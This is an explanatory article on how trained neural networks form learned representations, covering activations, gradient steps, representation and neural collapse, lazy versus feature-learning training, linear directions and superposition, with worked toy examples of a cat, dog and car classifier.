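# Learned representations: what a trained model encodes and how it judges new data

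## What is a learned representation?

A learned representation is the list of numbers that a trained model computes from an input, such as a photo or a sentence, on the way to its answer. These models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, using examples with known answers, until most of the network's answers are right. The network receives a photo as pixel values and, over several steps, turns them into a shorter list that depends less on the exact pixels and more on what the photo shows. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) similarly describes representations as transformed versions of the input that capture what a later task needs.

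### From a photo to a vector

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and a digital photo is already one. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes an image classifier that took in photos of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers per photo. To turn text into vectors, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a learned vector for each token.

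Between input and output lie the hidden layers. A layer is a row of units, often called neurons, and each unit does the same small calculation. It multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. (In image networks, units in the early layers take in only a small patch of the picture.) Stripped of its layer numbers, the equation in *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) is

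a′ = σ(W a + b)

where a is the vector coming in, a′ the vector going out, W the table of weights, b the biases and σ the nonlinear function. Krizhevsky and colleagues used max(0, x), which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. That small kink matters a great deal. Weighted sums of weighted sums are only weighted sums again, so without it a network of any depth could do no more than a single layer.

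The numbers a layer outputs are called activations, and the vector of activations at a given layer is the input's representation at that layer. A photo therefore has one representation per layer. In the 2012 network, the input has 150,528 numbers and the last hidden layer has 4,096.

### Weights and activations

That network has about 60 million weights and 650,000 neurons. It uses the same weights for all photos but computes a new set of activations, one per neuron, for each photo.

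A training set is the collection of known examples to which a model is fitted. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures error on those examples. Krizhevsky and colleagues used 1.2 million labelled photos, and the loss fell as their network gave more probability to the correct labels. Every photo contributed to the same 60 million weights, which ended up as a summary of the dataset. The weights cannot hold a full copy, since the photos contain about 3,000 pixel values for every weight, but they can retain traces of particular photos.

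Activations summarise one input. The weights do not change when the network processes unseen data (inputs that were not in the training set, whether or not they resemble it), so whatever is new about an input can show up only in the activations. Saying that a network has a detector for whiskers is therefore a claim about its weights. Evidence for that claim does not prove that the network detected whiskers in a particular photo, which is a claim about activations.

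### Features, by hand and by training

A feature is a property of inputs that the activations track, such as "contains fur". *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses the word for an input pattern that a particular layer encodes, and adopts the common working assumption that each feature has its own direction in activation space. Features need not have everyday names. In the first layer of the 2012 network, Krizhevsky and colleagues found units that responded to stripes of a particular width and slant, and others that responded to blobs of colour, though nobody had specified these features.

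For most of the field's history, engineers designed the features by hand. LeCun (2016) dates this approach to the late 1950s. An engineer wrote a fixed procedure to extract features, and only a simple classifier on top of it learned from data. Writing that procedure took careful engineering and considerable domain knowledge (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015). The turning point in computer vision was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photos into 1,000 classes. The winning entry, by Krizhevsky and colleagues, failed to include the right label among its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test photos. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed descriptions of small image patches, failed for 26.2%. The winning result slightly overstates the method's advantage because it averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on extra photos. A single network without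 the extra photos failed for 18.2%, still far less often than the runner-up. Vision researchers soon gave up hand-engineered features, according to *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021).

### Cat, dog and car

For example, suppose a classifier sorts photos into cat, dog and car, and its last hidden layer has only two units. Each photo can then be drawn as a point on a plane. The output layer has two weights for each class, which together form the class vector.

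| Item | Position | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Cat class vector | (2, 0) | weights |
| Dog class vector | (-1, 1.73) | weights |
| Car class vector | (-1, -1.73) | weights |
| Clear photo of a cat | (1.5, 0.5) | activations |
| Ambiguous photo | (0.5, 0.8) | activations |

In this idealised example, the average activation for each class's training photos exactly equals its class vector, though the layer equation doesn't guarantee this. The three class vectors are also equally far apart, so the dog vector is as far from the cat vector as the car vector is.

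The calculation already described determines the two photos' positions. Suppose the layer before the last hidden one has three units, and the clear cat photo produces the activations (2, 0.5, 0) there. The first unit of the last hidden layer has weights 1, -1 and -1, which gives 2 - 0.5 - 0 = 1.5. The second has weights 0, 1 and -1, which gives 0 + 0.5 - 0 = 0.5. The ambiguous photo produces (1.3, 0.8, 0), which the same weights turn into (0.5, 0.8). The last hidden layer must leave out the cut at zero for photos to have negative coordinates.

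Researchers compare vectors with a handful of measures, which the cat and dog class vectors can illustrate.

- The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results: 2 × (-1) + 0 × 1.73 = -2. It rises when two vectors point the same way, and also when they are long.
- Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two points: √(3² + 1.73²), or about 3.46.
- Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths. Each of these vectors has length 2, so the result is -2/4 = -0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 120 degrees. The measure runs from -1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

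Cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and dot product can give conflicting results. The vectors (2, 0) and (4, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum, even though they are 2 apart. Their dot product is 8, while the dot product of (2, 0) with itself is 4, so by that measure (2, 0) is more similar to (4, 0) than to itself.

When researchers take a representation out of the model to compare it with others, they call it an embedding. Krizhevsky and colleagues used the 4,096 numbers in their network's last hidden layer as an embedding. For a few test photos, they found the training photos whose embeddings were closest by Euclidean distance. The closest photos to a dog showed dogs and the closest to an elephant showed elephants, in a variety of poses, even though the pixel values were generally not close. They presented these matches as an illustration and did not score them.

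A language model works the same way, with tokens in place of classes. After the words "the cat sat on the", its last hidden layer holds a vector for that point in the text, and its output layer holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model compares the hidden vector with each token's vector to give that token a raw score (a logit), and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The evenly spaced layout does not carry over, because points that are all equally far apart need almost as many dimensions as there are points, and a language model typically has far more tokens than dimensions. There is also no single right answer, since many tokens can properly follow the same text.

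Giving different words similar vectors can also be useful. Bengio and colleagues use the example of Tuesday and Thursday. If the two words have very similar vectors, they have very similar effects on everything the network computes from them, so what the network learns about one day largely holds for the other without separate training.

### What the numbers keep and what they discard

A representation is an abstraction in the sense that it discards some differences between inputs and keeps others. The toy classifier can do this with six weights. Suppose a brighter print of the clear cat photo produces (4, 1.5, 1) in the layer of three units, where the ordinary print produced (2, 0.5, 0). The next layer computes 4 - 1.5 - 1 = 1.5 and 1.5 - 1 = 0.5, which is the same point the ordinary print produced. The extra brightness raised the three values by 2, 1 and 1, and the weights cancel any change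 in those proportions, while a change in any other proportions moves the point.

The task determines which differences a representation should discard. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) writes that an image model should place cats near dogs and away from vehicles, keep breeds distinct, and represent animals the same way regardless of lighting and pose. A classifier that only labels images as cat, dog or car could also discard breed. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls doesn't matter for finding the way through, but it does when the rat looks for a place to climb out.

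Engineers can encourage a network to discard details they consider irrelevant. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained theirs on shifted and mirrored copies of each photo, and on copies with altered colour intensities, all with the original label. They reasoned that a change in lighting doesn't change what an object is. The colour changes alone cut the error rate of the network's first guesses by more than one percentage point.

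LeCun (2009) describes how representations usually become more invariant from one layer of a network to the next. He argues that using several stages gets around a dilemma between specificity and invariance. A representation has to leave out enough detail to group two photos of one cat, but keep enough to separate a cat from a dog.

A layer can rearrange information about the input as well as discard it, but it cannot add any, because it computes only from the layer before it. Baker and colleagues cite a result on networks trained only to name object categories. A weighted sum of activations could recover an object's pose from the middle layers, but not from the pixels or the output. The pixels contained the pose, but not in a form that a weighted sum could recover. The middle layers put it in that form although the task did not require it, and by the output the pose was either gone or no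 longer in that form. Baker and colleagues also discuss a theory that an ideal representation for a task would keep everything the task requires and nothing else, whereas the middle layers of these networks kept more.

### Encoded and used

Because of leftover information like this, we need to distinguish between what a layer encodes and what the model uses. Information is encoded at a layer if someone can recover it from the activations there, and it is used if changing it changes the output.

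The toy classifier encodes brightness in its layer of three units but does not use it. The bright print of the ambiguous photo produces (3.3, 1.8, 1) there, so for both photos the third activation is 0 in the ordinary print and 1 in the bright one. Brightness can therefore be read from that activation, yet swapping one print for the other changes neither the last hidden layer nor the output. Overwriting the third activation alone would be a misleading test, because that unit also carries information that separates cars from animals. Changing it from 0 to 1 moves the clear cat photo from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, -0.5). To test whether a network uses a property, the experimenter has to change the property itself rather than a unit that reflects it.

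Whether a property can be recovered from activations also depends on the method of recovery, so a claim that the property is encoded means little unless the reader knows what kind of method found it. *Readout Representation* (2025) contrasts a causal view, on which activations represent the input that produced them, with an informational view, on which they represent whatever a readout procedure can extract. On the informational view, a strong enough procedure finds almost anything. Baker and colleagues give the example of signals leaving the retina, which contain the identity of the object in view, but need much more processing before a weighted sum can pick it out. Researchers who test for encoding therefore tend to use a simple probe, a small model trained to predict the property from the activations.

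A successful probe is weak evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2021 in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the property mattered to the model's behaviour. The paper proposes removing or altering the information and checking whether later computations change as expected.

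Writers use the word "representation" in different senses. In the loosest sense that Baker and colleagues describe, which is common in machine learning, any non-constant function of the data counts as a representation, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Stricter senses require that the information suit some goal, or that the system act on it. Baker and colleagues decline to call one sense correct, since they think different research projects need different ones. Information that a model encodes but does not use can still be useful later. For example, an engineer who wanted to sort photos by brightness could fit a new output layer to the toy classifier's three units without changing any earlier weights.

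## How does training turn a dataset into a representation?

Before training, a network's weights are random, so its hidden layers arrange photos in a way unrelated to the task. Training then makes many small adjustments to the weights, and the hidden activations change only as a result.

### One gradient step

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write a basic version of the rule as

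θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where θ stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, so subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose engineers add the ambiguous photo from the cat, dog and car example to the training set, labeled dog. Its representation is (0.5, 0.8). The dot products with the class vectors are 1.00 for cat, 0.88 for dog and −1.88 for car. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 51%, 46% and 3%. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Here it is −ln 0.46, or 0.78.

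The gradient of this loss with respect to the representation has a simple form. It is the average of the class vectors, weighted by their probabilities, minus the correct class vector:

g = (0.51 × cat + 0.46 × dog + 0.03 × car) − dog

Without rounding, this comes to (1.54, −0.99). The loss falls fastest if the representation moves the opposite way, along (−1.54, 0.99), away from cat and towards dog. If the network had already given dog a probability of 100%, g would be zero and the photo would cause no change.

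The step can move the representation only by changing weights. The last hidden layer receives the activations (1.3, 0.8, 0), and each weight's gradient is its unit's entry in g times the activation the weight multiplies. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first unit's weights go from (1, −1, −1) to (0.80, −1.12, −1), and the second unit's from (0, 1, −1) to (0.13, 1.08, −1). The weights on the third activation stay the same because that activation is 0. The photo's representation is now (0.14, 1.03), and the probability of dog rises from 46% to 78%.

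A real step also changes the class vectors and the earlier layers. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, multiplies g by the weights to find which changes in the three-unit layer would lower the loss (a smaller first activation and larger second and third ones). It then repeats the calculation one layer further back. A unit that outputs 0 because its sum was negative passes nothing back, so that photo doesn't change its incoming weights.

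The network uses the same weights for every photo, so the step moves other photos too. The clear cat photo goes from (1.5, 0.5) to (1.04, 0.80), and its probability of cat drops from 97% to 84%. This photo moves further than the one that caused the step because its activations in the previous layer are larger and point in a similar direction. In practice, the software averages gradients over a batch of examples, so the errors on cat photos counteract this shift.

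The step also breaks the example's brightness invariance. The bright and ordinary prints of the ambiguous photo used to land on the same point, but the bright one now lands at (−0.38, 1.37). Nothing in the update rule protects an invariance. It has to come from the examples, such as copies of each photo at several brightnesses, or from the network's design. (The examples below go back to the original weights.)

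### Labels, next tokens and matching pairs

The direction of each training update depends on the loss, so the choice of loss affects what the network keeps. A network trained to predict class labels has to keep whatever separates the classes, but it doesn't have to keep differences within a class, such as an animal's breed.

A language model trains on the same cross-entropy loss, except that the correct label is the next token in the text. It therefore has to keep anything in the preceding text that changes the odds of what follows. To continue "Anna has a cat and Ben has a dog. Anna's pet likes to", a model does better if it tracks who owns which animal. Two passages with the same likely continuation can share a representation at the last layer. Earlier layers often need to keep more, because in a transformer, the usual design for language models, calculations for later tokens use the activations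 of earlier tokens.

Contrastive learning needs no labels. Engineers supply matching pairs, such as two altered copies of one photo or a photo and its caption, and the loss pulls matching embeddings together and pushes others apart. A common version is

loss = −ln [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, zⱼ)/τ) ]

where z is an embedding, z⁺ is its match, the zⱼ are all the candidates in the batch including the match, s is cosine similarity and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates close candidates. This is cross-entropy again, with the other examples in the batch in place of classes. The network has to keep what the two members of a pair share and other examples lack. If the copies differ in brightness, it can drop brightness. Breed helps to pick out one cat photo among many, so it is worth keeping, though the labels cat, dog and car would let it go. With captions, what counts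 is whatever people tend to mention.

In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) tracked how training moves concepts inside networks. For each concept, they fitted a region, a cone of directions with a minimum and maximum length, to the representations of its examples, and compared the regions at different points in training. During the contrastive training of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the regions changed throughout the network. Reinforcement learning on pretrained models produced smaller changes, limited to some concepts and layers. The two cases differ in both objective and stage of training, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The regions were also loose for visual concepts. In balanced tests on CLIP's image encoders, only about 53 to 55% of the photos inside a concept's region showed that concept.

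### Representation collapse

A loss that only pulled matching pairs together would have a trivial solution. If every weight in the last hidden layer were zero, the network would map every photo to (0, 0). The distance between any two matching photos would be zero, but the representation would be useless. This is representation collapse, in which a network maps different inputs to the same or nearly the same vector.

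Class labels discourage the network from mapping every photo to the same point. If it did, and the classes were equally common, the toy classifier could do no better than give each class a probability of one third, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. The part of the contrastive loss that pushes points apart has the same effect. If 256 candidates share one point, the loss is ln 256, or about 5.5, and the network can lower it only by spreading them out.

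Some methods don't explicitly push the embeddings of different inputs apart. BYOL trains one copy of a network to predict the embeddings of a second copy, which receives no gradients and whose weights slowly follow the first copy's. A collapsed network would still predict perfectly, but in practice training tends not to collapse. VICReg adds a penalty when the spread of any coordinate across a batch falls too low. It adds another when coordinates vary together, to prevent partial collapse, where embeddings differ only along a few directions.

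### When the hidden features barely move

In what researchers call the lazy regime, a network reaches a low training loss while its hidden features barely change. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training in this regime as governed by a fixed representation, so the network behaves like a kernel machine, a model that predicts from a preset measure of similarity between inputs. In the feature-learning, or rich, regime, the hidden features change to suit the task and often end up varying along only a few directions.

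A network can learn while barely changing its features, because small changes across many hidden units add up. The wider the layer, the less each unit has to change. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) counts a network as lazy if every hidden unit's weights stay within 1/√m of where they started, where m is the number of units in the layer. For example, if the output is the sum of 10,000 units' activations divided by 100, and training changes each activation by 0.01 in the helpful direction, each unit's contribution changes by only 0.0001, but the output changes by 1.

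*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) lists factors besides width, including the size of the initial weights, the scale of the output layer and the learning rate. The regimes are the ends of a continuum, so a real network can be partly lazy.

The difference affects performance on unseen data. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) built two networks to detect glasses in photos of faces. They froze the first layer of one at its random initial weights and trained every layer of the other. Both fitted the training set equally well, but the fully trained network made far fewer errors on test photos, and its first layer had large weights on the pixels around the eyes, where glasses appear. Freezing a layer is more restrictive than lazy training, which lets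 all layers change a little, so the experiment probably overstates how much lazy training increases test errors.

Feature learning can also happen late in training. In another experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a small star to the corner of photos of airplanes and trucks, and the star's colour indicated the class. The network soon classified nearly all 553 training photos correctly, but only about 80% of the test photos. With further training, its first layer put more weight on the star and test accuracy reached 99.38%. The test photos also had the star, so the network improved by learning to use it. Some researchers explain delayed generalisation on modular addition as a similar move out of the lazy regime.

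### Which input directions a network amplifies

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, developed a general account of which features a network learns. It rests on a matrix called the average gradient outer product:

A = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here f is the network's output, n is the number of training examples, and ∇f(xᵢ) lists how fast the output changes with each number in input xᵢ. This gradient is with respect to the input, whereas the gradient in the training step was with respect to the weights. For any direction z, the quantity zᵀAz is the average squared rate at which the output changes as inputs move along z. The proposal is that after training

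WᵀW ∝ A^α

for some positive power α, where W is the first layer's weight matrix. For deeper layers, the gradients are with respect to that layer's input. The matrix WᵀW records how much the layer stretches each direction, because zᵀWᵀWz is the squared length of Wz. In other words, a layer amplifies the directions that most affect the output.

The toy classifier's last hidden layer fits this pattern. Its input comes from the layer of three units, and the third column of the table is the sum of the squared changes in the three class scores.

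| Direction in the layer of three units | Squared length after the weights | Squared change in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1), more brightness | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0), cat against the others | 1 | 6 |
| (0, 1, −1), dog against car | 4 | 24 |

The last column is always six times the middle one, so the relation holds exactly with α = 1. It is exact here because the class vectors are evenly spaced, and real networks match it only approximately. In the 2022 preprint, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tasks with tabular data. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before comparing the matrices, which removes a source of mismatch.

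The matrix A also improved a kernel machine, which normally learns no features. The procedure fitted the machine, computed A from its predictions, reweighted the inputs with A and fitted the machine again. Average accuracy on the 121 tasks was 85.37%, compared with 83.76% for the same kind of kernel without reweighting. This modest gain suggests that A picks out useful features even without a neural network.

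The mathematical support is narrower. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves the relation for linear networks under particular training conditions, with α equal to one divided by the number of layers. It also gives a small nonlinear network for which the relation fails. The network adds the positive parts of two inputs, and its weights stretch all directions equally, so the relation would require some positive power of A to do the same. But if the inputs are spread evenly over positive and negative values, zᵀAz is three times as large along (1, 1) as along (1, −1), and no positive power of A removes that difference.

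*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch after long training runs on an artificial task. The directions that mattered for the task accounted for 83 to 90% of the gradient matrix's total, but only 29 to 50% of the squared weights. This contradicts the version with α = 1. The experiment did not test other powers.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an alternative that doesn't rely on an observed pattern. Many training runs use weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. When training has fully converged, this shrinkage and the gradient of the loss cancel, which gives

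WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i, gᵢ is the gradient of the unpenalised loss with respect to that input, and λ is the strength of weight decay. On networks with five hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and small photos, this formula generally matched the weights better than A did. The theorem covers any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, including layers in realistic networks. It says nothing about how training gets there, and large models often stop training before they converge.

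### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when a classifier keeps training after it gets essentially all its training examples right. The last hidden layer approaches a simple arrangement with four properties. For C classes, they are:

1. The training examples of each class shrink to a single point, their class mean. The covariance within classes, Σ_W, goes to zero.
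2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long, and the cosine similarity between any two approaches −1/(C − 1).
3. The output layer's class vectors become proportional to these centred class means.
4. The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the input's representation.

The class vectors of the toy classifier, (2, 0), (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73), form this arrangement. Each has length 2, and they add up to (0, 0), which is the overall mean if the classes are equally common. The cosine between each pair is −1/2, as it was for cat and dog, which equals −1/(C − 1) for C = 3. The class means equal the class vectors by assumption, which gives the third property. The fourth follows because, among vectors of equal length, the one with the largest dot product with a given vector is also the nearest to it. The collapse would be complete if every training photo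 sat exactly on its class mean.

No arrangement can spread the vectors further apart. The squared length of a sum of C unit vectors is C + C(C − 1) × (the average cosine between pairs). A squared length cannot be negative, so the average cosine cannot fall below −1/(C − 1).

After complete collapse, all training photos of cats have the same representation, so the last hidden layer no longer encodes their breed or pose. In that layer, dogs are also no closer to cats than cars are, because nothing in the labels trained the network to encode the similarity between cats and dogs.

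Papyan and colleagues trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets with three network designs, and selected the best classifier for each of the 21 combinations of dataset and design. All 21 moved towards neural collapse. The result is clearest under the conditions they used, which were equally large classes and no altered copies of images in training. The collapse is gradual, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that it begins before training error reaches zero.

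It is less clear whether collapse helps with unseen data. Continued training raised test accuracy in 18 of the 21 cases, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points, but one ImageNet classifier fell from 65.04% to 62.38%. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that representations of test photos did not collapse in the same way. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training set was associated with worse performance on test data or new tasks. Collapse on the training set is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will generalise.

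(Model collapse is unrelated: it refers to the decline of generative models that train on the output of other models.)

### Geometry near class boundaries

Neural collapse concerns the training examples, but Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, studied an ideal classifier over the whole distribution of possible inputs, including ambiguous ones. They showed that minimising the average cross-entropy loss means maximising the mutual information between the classes and the last hidden layer's activations, which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the class. The output layer then has to turn the activations into the right probabilities.

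In wide networks with little noise, the ideal representation stretches the space between inputs near a class boundary. Suppose someone morphs a photo of a cat into a photo of a dog in equal steps. The class probabilities barely change at first, change quickly in the middle and then settle. The representation likewise moves in short steps inside each class and long steps near the boundary, where small errors are most likely to change the answer. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found that the stretching is generally greatest close to the boundary but not exactly on it. Their experiments with simple artificial data and handwritten digits agreed with the theory, which describes optimal learning from a full distribution rather than from a limited training set.

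Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026), in *Beyond Local Linearity*, measured the geometry of much more realistic image networks. They changed a photo's pixels in random directions by increasing amounts η and computed

r = (average squared movement of the representation) / (squared movement predicted from tiny changes)

For very small changes, r is 1 by definition. In every trained network examined, r rose above 1 as the changes grew, peaked and then fell, a pattern called the bump. Untrained networks had no comparable peak. When three network designs were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the bump appeared early in training and mostly remained.

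A network trained on the same photos with random labels reached 89.5% accuracy on the training set by memorising labels, but only 10.6% on test photos, about the same as guessing. No comparable bump formed, and none formed when the inputs were random noise. Fitting a training set is therefore not enough to produce this geometry, which appeared only in networks that had a real pattern to learn. Stretching near class boundaries might explain the bump, but the experiments do not establish its cause. They also average over random pixel changes, which can produce images unlike any natural photo when the changes are large.

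### What theory can explain so far

Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle to a theory of training is complexity rather than missing data, since researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient as a network trains. Most exact accounts of how features develop therefore describe simplified networks.

One popular simplification is the deep linear network, which leaves out the nonlinear functions. It can compute only what a single linear layer can, but its training is still complicated because the layers' weights multiply one another. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), these networks learn in stages in the feature-learning regime. In each stage, the loss stays level, then drops as the network adds one more independent direction to its solution. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep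 Linear Networks* (2026) also uses deep linear networks to compare learned features with fixed ones, including cases where the fixed ones generalise better.

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) keeps the nonlinear functions but replaces ordinary training with a simpler procedure, motivated by the early steps of gradient descent. Each layer in turn finds the directions in its input most strongly related to the labels, keeps those, and passes them through a random nonlinear function.

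Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study how many examples a network with one hidden layer needs to find the few hidden directions that the labels depend on. The inputs are random numbers with no structure, and gradient descent changes only the first layer.

In the simplest case Montanari and Wang study, the label is the square of the input's position along one direction. Positions of 2 and −2 get the same label, so the first gradients average out and contain almost no information about the direction. The network first fits the training examples without finding the direction. If there are enough examples, the curvature of the loss then creates a downhill path towards it, and test error drops late in training. For a network with a single hidden unit, Montanari and Wang predict that this takes about 6 examples per input dimension, which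 matches their simulations. The best efficient algorithm known needs about 0.5 per dimension. They proved when the downhill path appears, but they support the claim that gradient descent follows it only with a heuristic argument and simulations.

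## In what form does a network encode concepts?

Training gives a network useful activations but doesn't label them with the concepts they represent. Researchers have looked for concepts in single neurons, in directions (weighted combinations of many neurons' activations), and in curved lines or surfaces within the space of activations. The choice matters because explaining a network's behaviour requires breaking it into parts, and the wrong parts can make a simple computation look complicated.

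### Single neurons

The easiest way to study a neuron is to run many inputs through the network and see which ones activate the neuron most. Researchers say the neuron "fires" on those inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for one visual feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some real neurons behave like this, though they seemed rare in the language models of 2022.

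*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched language models for neurons that each detect a single feature, using probes limited to k neurons at a time. If a probe with k = 1 predicts a feature well, its neuron may be a detector for that feature. Early layers appeared to spread many features over combinations of neurons, while some neurons in middle layers seemed dedicated to a single feature.

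Other neurons are harder to interpret. The best-known one, in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another, in the classifier ResNet50, that fires on lipstick and wild boars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to one. The label depends on how broadly the concepts are defined. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the concept is mammals and polysemantic if the concepts are species.

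Rotating a layer's vectors can produce mixed neurons without changing a classifier's scores. Suppose we rotate every vector in the toy classifier's last hidden layer by 45 degrees. The cat class vector goes from (2, 0) to (1.41, 1.41) and the clear cat photo from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.71, 1.41). Their dot product is still 3, and no other score changes either. But the first neuron, which was positive for cats and negative for the other two classes, is now positive for both cats and cars. Its value is 1.41 at the cat class vector, 0.52 at the car vector and −1.93 at the dog vector.

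We can rotate that layer freely only because it has no nonlinear function. The function max(0, x), for example, acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its inputs would change which values it sets to zero. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number* notes that nonlinear functions somewhat encourage networks to align meanings with individual neurons, though polysemantic neurons remain.

A transformer has both kinds of space. Each layer contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose hidden neurons each apply a nonlinear function. When one of these neurons fires, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. There is much less reason to expect meaning in a single coordinate of the residual stream than in a single MLP neuron. Researchers who study neurons therefore mostly study MLPs, while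 those who study directions often work in the residual stream.

### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode features as directions. Written out, it is

h(x) ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where h(x) is the representation of input x, b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature in x, which is zero if the feature is absent. This makes two claims. Features combine by addition, so a feature contributes the same vector whatever else the input contains. And the strength of a feature changes how far the representation moves along its direction, but not the direction itself.

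Brightness fits the formula in the toy classifier's three-unit layer, because printing either photo brighter adds the same vector, (2, 1, 1), to the layer's activations. Half as much extra brightness should add (1, 0.5, 0.5). Brightness has a direction in this layer but no neuron of its own, since all three units also help to separate the classes.

A sum of enough vectors can produce any representation, so the hypothesis is meaningful only if the directions match properties that matter for the task or that people can recognise, and if few of them are active for any one input. The formula allows directions that are not perpendicular, and it allows more directions than dimensions.

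Much of the evidence that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space comes from probes that find these directions and from interventions that change the output by pushing activations along them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reviews both approaches, including attempts to strengthen a model's representation of honesty. These results show that some features are roughly linear, but not that all are, because the methods search only for directions and would miss features encoded in other ways.

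### Superposition

A layer with n neurons can have at most n perpendicular directions, but a language model probably needs many more features than that. Superposition is the proposal that the network represents these features using directions that are not all perpendicular.

Suppose a network has to store three features, each either 0 or 1, in two numbers and recover them later. It can use the directions

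d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

which are 120 degrees apart, like the class vectors for cat, dog and car. To recover a feature, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others.

| Active features | Stored vector | Dot products | After the cut at zero |
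|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, its value can be read back exactly. When two are active, each halves the other's reading, an effect researchers call interference. When three are active, their readings cancel to zero.

Whether superposition reduces error depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each of three features is active with probability p, independently of the others. A network without superposition could give two features a neuron each and always guess the average for the third, which gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p). With three overlapping directions, the error is 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so the expected error is 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³. The two expected errors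 are equal at p = 1/3. If each feature is active half the time, superposition is worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25. If each is active 1% of the time, superposition has an error of 0.00015 against 0.0099, which is about 65 times smaller. Superposition therefore works better when features are sparse, as many features of text are. Very few passages, for example, mention wild boars.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes five concepts that share two neurons. If their directions form a regular pentagon, neighbours overlap by 0.31, so the network has to subtract 0.31 from each reading before setting negative values to zero. When the first and third concepts are active together, their sum points exactly at the second. The first three readings are 0.19, 0.62 and 0.19, so after the subtraction only the second concept registers, even though it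 was not active. In Astral Codex Ten's version, "dog" and "heart" together can register as "apple".

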